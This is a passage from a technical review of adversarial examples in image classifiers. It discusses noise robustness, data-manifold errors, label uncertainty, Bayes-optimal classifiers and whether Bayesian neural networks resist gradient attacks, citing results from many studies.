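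MNIST was the exception. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted small $\ell_\infty$ changes but labelled only 78.2% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned the thresholding that Schmidt and colleagues built into their MNIST networks, which makes its response far from linear. With a threshold of 0.5, noise of this strength pushes about 5% of fully black or white pixels across it.

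### What a noise test can miss

Sutton and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems opposed to this one: adding random noise is an inefficient way to find or remove adversarial examples. They drew their noise uniformly from a ball of radius $R$ around the image. If a flat boundary lies at distance $D$, they prove that the chance of an error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{D^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

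For a CIFAR-10 image and noise with $R = 5D$, the limit is about $3 \times 10^{-28}$. In Ford and colleagues' example, the noise is 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary, and the limit rises to 3%, consistent with their error rate of 1%. The two results therefore describe the same geometry, but with noise scaled differently. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the noise at a multiple of the smallest attack's length, while Ford and colleagues fix the noise per pixel, so its total length grows as $\sqrt{n}$.

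Sutton and colleagues' measurements also test how flat the boundary is. At $R = 10D$, the theorem allows at most one error in 10 million draws, so 2,000 draws should expose an error for no more than 0.02% of images. In a typical two-class CIFAR-10 problem, 2,000 draws exposed an error for about 41% of the vulnerable test images. The boundary may bend towards those images, or the nearest error may be closer than $D$, which the team measured along the direction of a particular attack. If the nearest error were half as far away, a flat boundary would produce errors in nearly every set of 2,000 draws.

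*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, evaluated 229 networks on seven datasets and confirms that a network can pass a noise test but fail against an attacker. The table gives its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform and changes each pixel value by at most the stated limit, on a 0–1 scale. The noise columns count only images that the network labelled correctly without noise.

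| Training | Clean accuracy | Still correct in noise up to 0.03 | Still correct in noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| On images with uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Under the weaker noise, a network with no robust accuracy and one with 46.3% robust accuracy differ in accuracy by half a percentage point. The half-space formula explains how this can happen. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017, so an image whose nearest error is 0.1 away would change label in only about four of every billion noisy copies. Yet if the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, an attacker can reach that error by changing each value by less than half a grey level. The stronger noise separates the networks better because it reaches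 errors that are farther away.

Frequent errors in noise are therefore evidence of errors nearby, but rare errors in weak noise are poor evidence of safety. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually brings robustness to random noise, but not vice versa. Ford and colleagues used this asymmetry to check several published ImageNet defences that others had already shown to rely on gradient masking. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

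Other kinds of image damage follow the pattern less well. In Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised average accuracy over a range of corruptions from 76.3% to 80.9%, but cut accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that robustness to attacks is independent of robustness to common damage such as blur, noise and rotation. Their conclusion is too strong for Gaussian noise, where a geometric formula connects the two kinds of robustness, but no comparable formula covers fog or contrast.

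### Errors on and off the data manifold

Adversarial examples may be a different kind of mistake from ordinary errors, even if both lie in the same error set. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, asked whether the two occur on equally difficult images. Nobody can measure the difficulty of a photograph exactly, so they invented the task of deciding whether a drawn curve crosses itself, which has computable answers.

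A program generated each 60 × 60 image from 1,200 numbers that set the curve's shape. The images it can produce form the data manifold, a small part of the space of all possible pixel patterns. Changing the 1,200 numbers moves an image along the manifold, while changing its pixels directly almost always takes it off. The program can recompute the true label after every change to the numbers.

A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million images, none repeated, labelled 98.75% of test images correctly. For each test image, the researchers estimated how much the curve had to change to make a crossing appear or disappear. Of the ordinary errors, 53% were within the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of all test images. The network's ordinary errors were mostly on curves that a person would also find hard to judge.

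A PGD perturbation of the pixels with $\ell_2$ length 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. Unlike ordinary errors, the misclassified images were no closer to the true boundary than images in general, and many contained an obvious crossing. When Kindermans and Staats confined the attack to the manifold, accuracy never fell below 94.8% at any of the nine sizes they tried, a loss of 4 percentage points instead of 86. The few remaining errors were closer to the true boundary than typical images, but not as close as ordinary errors. Larger movements along the manifold were less effective, partly because they took curves past the ambiguous stage and made them easy to classify again.

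The researchers also trained the network on a wider range of images by adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.08$. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly on hard images. This fits the half-space formula. If the boundary is flat and an error lies within 0.15 of an image, the network must mislabel at least 3% of that image's noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$. Noise training that brings this error rate below 3% would therefore also remove any error within 0.15 of the image.

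These results challenge the idea that a network errs where it is unsure, because Kindermans and Staats's pixel attacks succeeded mostly on images that gave the network no good reason to be uncertain. If "unsure" means that the image is hard to judge, the idea describes the ordinary errors well but not the adversarial ones, which occur on easy and hard images alike. If it means only that the top two logits are close, the idea may still hold, but those near-ties would have to be common on images whose answer is obvious. Kindermans and Staats did not measure the logit gaps.

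It is unclear how far this extends to photographs. In Ford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, noise training protected networks much less. Even for the curves, the protection weakened at higher resolution, with accuracy at 88.5% on 120 × 120 images when the attack was doubled in length to keep the change per pixel the same. Kindermans and Staats point out that the volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so filling it with training examples requires ever more data.

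Closeness to the other class doesn't always explain errors on the manifold. In the two-sphere experiment, the attack searched only the sphere the data came from and still found errors, even though all points on that sphere are equally far from the other class. In the curve task, by contrast, the training images were far more varied and the two classes meet at a true boundary, so most of the remaining mistakes could fall on the hardest cases.

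### Why training leaves errors off the manifold

Ordinary training gives a network little information about images that the data never include. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) proved in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that a trained two-layer ReLU network is more vulnerable to attacks that leave the data manifold when the gap between the number of input values and the manifold's dimension is larger. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs does not suffer, so a normal test would not reveal the vulnerability.

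This suggests that compressing images to their most important dimensions should make networks robust, but in practice it has not. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, proposed an explanation that connects errors off the manifold with the ordinary difficulty of telling classes apart. They broadened the term "off-manifold" to include any direction in which the data vary little. Their example is a classifier for birds and insects. Wing length varies a great deal and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. To tell those insects from birds, the classifier must also use a feature that varies little, such as the presence of a beak.

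Gradient descent learns such a feature slowly. The curvature of the training loss in each direction depends on how much the data vary in that direction, and the direction with the highest curvature limits the step size. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another has 0.1, the curvatures differ by a factor of about 10,000, so a step size that suits the first is about 10,000 times too small for the second. The error soon falls to a level set by the overlap between the classes, then decreases slowly.

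In one of the team's experiments, a network had perfect training and test accuracy after 100 passes through the data, but its boundary kept moving away from the data long afterwards. Longer training improved robustness, as did second-order methods, which adjust the step to the curvature in each direction. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, hindered these gains. The theorems cover only logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In contrast, Tanay and Griffin made classifiers more robust by limiting the weights in low-variance directions. Which remedy is right depends on whether those directions separate the classes or contain only noise.

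### Attacks that also change what people see

As networks become more robust, some of their errors under attack start to look like ordinary hard cases. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of $\ell_\infty$ size up to 8/255. They showed the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified to three members of their team and to GPT-4.

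The three people labelled only about 64% of these images correctly on average. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four raters could recognise the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. The benchmark counts such an image as an error only because it keeps the original label after the picture has changed. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

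The share of invalid images suggests that about 28% of this network's failures were excusable in the same sense as the hard curves, though this is a rough estimate because there were only three raters, all from the research team. The raters could still recognise the original class in the other 1,902 images.

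## Which uncertainty: ambiguous labels, limited data or the network's own scores?

Some attacked pictures confuse people as well as networks, and no amount of training would settle what they show. A network can also be unsure because it has seen too few similar pictures, or it can simply give two classes nearly equal scores. Researchers use the word "uncertainty" for all three:

- Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the data. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. More data can't remove it.
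- Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data could reduce. It is high where the training set has few examples near the input, so that many different rules fit the data equally well.
- Output uncertainty is the spread of the probabilities that a network predicts. High prediction entropy and a small logit gap are both signs of it.

Cubuk and colleagues' 2017 claim concerns only uncertainty in the network's outputs. They measured the gaps between logits, not disagreement among people or shortages of data. A small gap may come from either of these or from something else.

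Separating the causes takes more than one network. Let $p_w$ be the prediction of a network with weights $w$, and average over all the weights that fit the training data. With $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty of the average prediction splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\big) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big] + I$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which represents ambiguity. The second, $I$, measures how much the networks disagree, which represents ignorance. If two networks both give a digit a 50% chance of being a 1, the total is 0.69 and $I$ is zero. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, so the total is still 0.69, but $I$ is 0.64.

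Lu and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network by turning each of CLIP's $C$ logits into an amount of evidence for the corresponding class. They measure uncertainty as $C/(\alpha_0 + C)$, where $\alpha_0$ is the total evidence. With ten classes, the uncertainty is 0.5 if each class has evidence 1 and about 0.01 if each has evidence 100. The predicted probabilities are 10% per class in both cases, so the same undecided output can be based on little or much evidence.

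### When the best possible classifier is vulnerable

If ambiguous data caused adversarial examples, even the most accurate possible classifier would have them. This classifier, called Bayes-optimal, uses the true probability of every image under each class and chooses the more likely class. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built datasets for which they could calculate them.

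They first worked out when the optimal classifier is robust. Suppose each class is a round Gaussian cloud with the same small spread, and the centres are a distance $D$ apart. The boundary is then flat and lies halfway between the centres, and in any number of dimensions, almost every point keeps its classification under any $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than about $D/2$.

The result changes when one class is much more tightly packed than the other in some direction. Suppose both classes have mean 0 along that direction, but the standard deviation is 0.01 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. If nothing else separates the classes, the two densities are equal at about ±0.03. The optimal rule assigns everything between those points to class 1 and everything else to class 2. This rule is 98.7% accurate, but a change of 0.03 is enough to make it misclassify almost any point in class 1.

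Labels in this example are hardly ambiguous, since the optimal rule is nearly always right. The classifier is right to change its answer just outside the narrow band, because a point there is more likely to belong to class 2. Richardson and Weiss still count this as an adversarial example because they use the prediction-change definition. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* points out that even under a definition that requires an error, an optimal classifier can have adversarial examples if the data leave gaps in the input space. Accuracy on the data does not constrain how the classifier labels points in those gaps.

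To make realistic images, Richardson and Weiss fitted a statistical model to each class of real pictures and drew new pictures from the models. Each model describes a class as a collection of flat sheets in pixel space with noise around them. They made 12 two-class datasets of faces, such as smiling versus not smiling, and three of handwritten digits. In the symmetric version, the noise has the same small variance around every sheet, while in the asymmetric version each class also has a component with much larger variance. The optimal classifier was close to 100% accurate on every dataset, so few of the pictures were ambiguous.

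On the male and female faces, with pixel values from 0 to 1, fooling the optimal classifier took an average $\ell_2$ change of 0.9 in the asymmetric version and 3.3 in the symmetric one. Changes below 1.5 were almost invisible on these faces, while changes around 3 were visible.

The researchers then trained ordinary classifiers on the symmetric datasets, where a robust and accurate rule exists. The table gives results for the smiling task.

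| Classifier | Average $\ell_2$ change needed to fool it |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| SVM with radial basis functions | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM | 0.58 |

The convolutional networks were accurate but vulnerable on all 15 datasets. Making the networks wider or deeper, training them longer, or using up to a million training images made no noticeable difference. Adversarial training produced a robust network at only one setting, and that network's accuracy was well below the optimal classifier's.

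The SVM with radial basis functions, which compares an image with stored training examples, learned from the same images as the convolutional networks and was much more robust. Richardson and Weiss therefore attributed the networks' vulnerability to how they learn, not to ambiguity or a lack of information. But the SVM's robustness may be overstated, because it was measured with a gradient attack and this kind of classifier can have very small gradients. By contrast, a theorem supports the robustness of the optimal classifier.

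The same ranking appeared on real photographs, for five face attributes and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. On CIFAR-10, however, the more robust SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the convolutional networks. Nobody knows the optimal classifier for those photographs, so the experiment can't show whether any classifier could be both as accurate as the networks and as robust as the SVM.

### Images that people disagree about

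CIFAR-10 does contain some ambiguous pictures. A companion dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how many people chose each label for each of the 10,000 test images. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, turned these votes into a score for each image:

$$\text{label uncertainty} = 1 - (\text{share for the official label}) + (\text{share for the most popular other label})$$

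If 70% of people see a cat, 20% see a dog and the official label is "cat", the score is 0.5. If the official label is "dog", the score is 1.5, which suggests a labelling mistake. The score is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one.

An image scores 1 or more when people choose another label at least as often as the official one. More than 80% of the test images scored below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set, so the networks err more often on images that people find difficult. Even so, an average of 0.23 means that at most 23% of the misclassified images can score 1 or more. For the rest, people chose the official label more often than any other.

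Zhang and Evans used the scores to estimate the highest robust accuracy that a classifier with a given error rate could achieve. Earlier estimates relied on concentration of measure alone. They came from searching, without using the labels, for the error set that contains a given share of images and has as few other images near it as possible. This search can pick an implausible set. When two Gaussian classes sit side by side, it picks a set on the far side of one class, where inputs are easy for every classifier to label, but real classifiers make their mistakes near the border between the classes.

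To exclude such sets, Zhang and Evans required the error set to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17, like the errors of real networks. For classifiers that mislabel 8% of clean CIFAR-10 images and attacks of $\ell_\infty$ size 8/255, this requirement lowered the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82%. The best network of the time reached 66%.

These figures give a rough breakdown of the 34% of images on which that network failed. Ordinary errors account for 8 points and concentration of measure for 2 more. Requiring realistic label uncertainty adds another 8, which leaves 16 unexplained. Zhang and Evans conclude that uncertain inputs may be a more fundamental cause of robust networks' vulnerability than concentration of measure. This is reasonable given 8 points against 2, although the ceilings come from an approximate search. Ordinary networks have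 robust accuracy close to zero at this perturbation size, so the same breakdown leaves about 82 points unexplained.

Letting a classifier decline to answer on ambiguous images leads to the same conclusion. Zhang and Evans removed the 2% of test images with label-ambiguity scores above 0.7 and measured an adversarially trained network on the rest. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if the attack had fooled it on every removed image. The ambiguous images were unusually fragile, but about 96% of the failures under attack were on the other images.

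### Perturbations that leave the true answer alone

A classifier may also be vulnerable because it learned an imperfect rule from too few examples. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, isolate this cause by studying attacks that change the learned score but not the true score.

In their basic model, the true label is the sign of the score $w_\star \cdot x$, and the classifier has learned weights $\hat w$ that point in a slightly different direction. A perturbation $\delta$ preserves the true score if $w_\star \cdot \delta = 0$, meaning that it is at right angles to the true weights. It can therefore affect the prediction only through $\hat w_\perp$, the part of the learned weights that is also at right angles to the true ones. For perturbations of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$, an attack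 that flips the prediction while preserving the true score exists exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat w_\perp \rVert_2 \;\ge\; |\hat w \cdot x|$$

In two dimensions, let the true weights be $(1, 0)$, so only the first coordinate matters. Suppose the classifier has learned the weights $(1,\ 0.5)$ and the input is $(0.3,\ 0.1)$. The true score is 0.3 and the learned score is $0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35$. The wrongly learned part is $(0,\ 0.5)$, with length 0.5, so an attacker moving the input in that direction needs a perturbation of length $0.35/0.5 = 0.7$. Moving the input to $(0.3,\ -0.6)$ brings the learned score to $0.3 - 0.3 = 0$ and leaves the true score at 0.3.

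If more data improves the learned weights to $(1,\ 0.1)$, the learned score becomes 0.31, and an attack that preserves the true score must have length 3.1. An attack that may also change the true score needs a length of about 0.31 with either set of weights. Better learning therefore protects against changes that shouldn't matter, but it doesn't move the input away from the true boundary.

The condition also connects limited data with the logit gap. In a two-class linear model, the gap is $|\hat w \cdot x|$, while limited data affects how steeply the score changes in irrelevant directions. A small gap makes an attack easier, but if the learned weights were exactly right, an attack of this kind would fail however small the gap was.

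High dimension magnifies small mistakes in the weights. Suppose that the inputs have $d$ independent Gaussian values, scaled so that a typical input has length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the learned and true weights. The share of inputs for which such an attack exists is

$$2\,\Phi\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\sin\theta\big) - 1$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is again the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$. At an angle of 8.1 degrees, the classifier is 95.5% accurate. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a tenth of the input's length, an attacker can flip 3.6% of inputs when $d = 10$ but 57% when $d = 3{,}072$. The classifier's accuracy is the same in both cases.

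Vilucchio and colleagues divide the remaining error in the weights into two parts. The algorithmic gap is the difference between the learned weights and the best that any method could learn from the same examples, and better training can close it. The statistical gap is the error that even the best method would leave. In their model, the lowest achievable error rate falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the number of examples per input dimension, but never reaches zero. Once the angle is small, doubling the data roughly halves it and doubles the perturbation an attacker needs. If the true weights can take only a few possible values or are mostly zero, a learner may recover them exactly from a finite number of examples, which eliminates the statistical gap.

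In these terms, Richardson and Weiss's convolutional networks seem to have a large algorithmic gap, because another method learned a more robust rule from the same pictures.

### More parameters, two kinds of error

Vilucchio and colleagues also studied what happens when a model has more parameters than it needs. In their setup, the true label depends on $d$ hidden values. The classifier sees $p$ noisy features computed from those values and assigns one weight to each. The attacker changes the hidden values without changing the true score. The classifier uses adversarial training with well-chosen settings.

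Whether extra parameters make a model more robust depends on how one counts errors. The consistent robust error includes every input that is wrong after the attack, even if it was already wrong before. The consistent boundary error includes only inputs that the attack turns from right to wrong. As the number of features per training example grew over the plotted range, the consistent robust error fell, while the consistent boundary error stayed roughly constant or rose slightly. The extra parameters therefore improved overall performance but did not make correct predictions harder to overturn.

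With extremely many features, both trends reverse, so the first measure rises and the second falls. The second falls because the learned score loses its correlation with the true one, so the classifier gets fewer inputs right and an attacker has fewer correct answers to change. A two-layer ReLU network trained on the same kind of data showed the same overall pattern. The researchers suggest that such reversals may explain why studies of network size and robustness disagree.

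The theory explains how limited data can produce errors that an ordinary accuracy test hardly reveals, as Schmidt and colleagues' example did with a different model. But its Gaussian inputs vary continuously across the true boundary, whereas photographs of cats and trucks do not blend into each other. In the 3,072-dimensional example, an attacker who is allowed to change the true score can flip the classification of nearly every input with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, even if the classifier has learned the true rule. The theory also assumes a known true score, which nobody has for photographs, so it is unknown how much of real networks' vulnerability the theory explains.

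### Networks that know what they don't know

If gaps in the training data are dangerous mainly because a network still gives confident answers there, a network that gives less confident answers there should be safer. Bayesian neural networks are designed to do this. Instead of learning a single set of weights, they use the training data to update a probability distribution over all sets of weights, then average the predictions over that distribution. Networks sampled from it agree where the data determine the answer but can disagree far from the data, which makes the average prediction uncertain.

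Gal and Smith proved that an idealised network of this kind has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. First, its output must stay the same under every change that preserves the true label, such as shifting a digit sideways. Second, its epistemic uncertainty must be high everywhere except near the training examples and the versions of them produced by such changes.

In the proof, a prediction is confident if the network gives one of the two classes a probability above 90%. The idealised network is certain and correct on its training examples, and its output changes continuously, so each example has a small ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all the balls, the second condition keeps both probabilities at or below 90%. Every input therefore either lies close to a training example and is classified correctly, or gets a prediction that is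 not confident.

The two-sphere problem illustrates the first condition. A network that ignores rotations needs only one training point from each sphere. Rotating those two points produces every other point, so the network makes no errors on the spheres for an attacker to find.

Gal and Smith stress that the theorem doesn't prove such a network exists. The second condition also assumes much of what needs explaining, since it requires the network to be unsure wherever it might be wrong. And the balls may be tiny, in which case an attacker could push an image out of its ball and make the network unsure of it. Their definition doesn't count this as a successful attack.

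The experiment used 5,000 artificial digits and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most exact practical way to sample the weights. An attack with a maximum perturbation of 0.1 changed the Bayesian network's label on 14% of images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%. At a limit of 0.2, the attack changed the label on 32% of images for the Bayesian network and 97% for the ordinary one. The Bayesian network's predictions on attacked images were also much more uncertain, with an average entropy of 0.59 compared with 0.03 for the ordinary network.

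The attack drew a new network from the distribution for every gradient, so each step followed the slope of one sampled network instead of the slope of the average used for prediction. A stronger attack might have done better. Gal and Smith also tested dropout, an approximation that needs less computation and switches off random units. Dropout left "holes" far from the data where the network gave confident predictions for meaningless images.

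### Cancelling gradients

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) offered a different reason to expect robustness. They considered networks with ample capacity and unlimited training data. Every network in the Bayesian average then fits the data perfectly, so its loss is constant along the data manifold and can slope only in directions that leave the manifold.

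The data do not constrain the network in those directions. For every network whose loss rises steeply along one of them, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope. If the prior distribution over weights favours neither, their gradients cancel when averaged, as slopes of 50 and −50 average to zero. The average gradient then gives an attack no direction to follow.

The theorem concerns the gradient at the image, not the distance to the nearest error, and it requires infinite data. To test finite networks, Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing pictures. The average gradient shrank as they included more sampled networks. Attacks appeared to barely reduce accuracy, with a reported 97% on MNIST digits attacked with PGD.

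Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, traced this result to mistakes in the code. They examined the experiments of Carbone and colleagues and those of a follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022). The code applied the softmax function twice and averaged the gradients of the individual networks instead of taking the gradient of their average prediction. Very large logits then caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to exactly zero. This gradient masking made the networks appear more robust than they were.

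After Feng and colleagues corrected the attack and rescaled the logits, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from the reported 97% to 2.19% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference, which takes less compute. They dispute the evidence that real networks come close enough to the conditions of the infinite-data theorem to benefit from it, but not the theorem itself.

In their own experiments, they compared four Bayesian methods with ordinary training. On MNIST, under PGD attacks of $\ell_\infty$ size 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, a small convolutional network kept 0.57% accuracy with HMC and 1.10% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the three Bayesian methods that could handle a ResNet-18 kept between 4% and 6% accuracy. They found no significant difference from ordinary networks.

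A network that is easy to fool might still be more uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of both, rejected the images with the most uncertain predictions first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that always rejected clean images first 12.5%.

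On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, the Bayesian networks scored between 19% and 23%. They were usually more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, even though the attack was designed only to cause errors. HMC, the most exact method, scored 63% on MNIST. An attack that also reduced uncertainty lowered this to 60%, still slightly better than chance. HMC is practical only for networks with a few hundred thousand parameters, far fewer than most image classifiers have.

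These failures do not rule out limited data as a partial cause of adversarial examples. The sampled networks may share the same weakness, in which case their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool separately trained networks, which suggests that such weaknesses are shared.

### Uncertainty about the attacker

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, accept that Bayesian networks are not robust by default and add a fourth unknown, the attacker's behaviour. They represent this behaviour as a probability distribution over the altered inputs $x'$ that the attacker might produce from a clean input $x$.

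One defence works after training. Given a suspicious image, it averages the predictions for the clean images the attacker could have started from, weighted by how probable each image is. This requires the probability that an attack would turn a particular clean image into the one observed, which is hard to calculate for many-step attacks such as PGD.

The other defence works during training. For each training image, the network learns to give the correct label a high average probability over all the altered versions that the attacker might produce:

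$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \mid x,\,w}\big[\,p_w(y \mid x')\,\big]$$

This method becomes ordinary adversarial training if all the probability falls on the worst perturbation and one set of weights replaces the distribution over weights. According to Arce and colleagues, training on a spread of attacks can protect against kinds of attack not used in training. Unlike the averaging in a standard Bayesian network, the method directly penalises errors at the points an attacker can reach. However, it needs an assumed attacker from the start, and it does not explain why such small perturbations fool a network trained without one.
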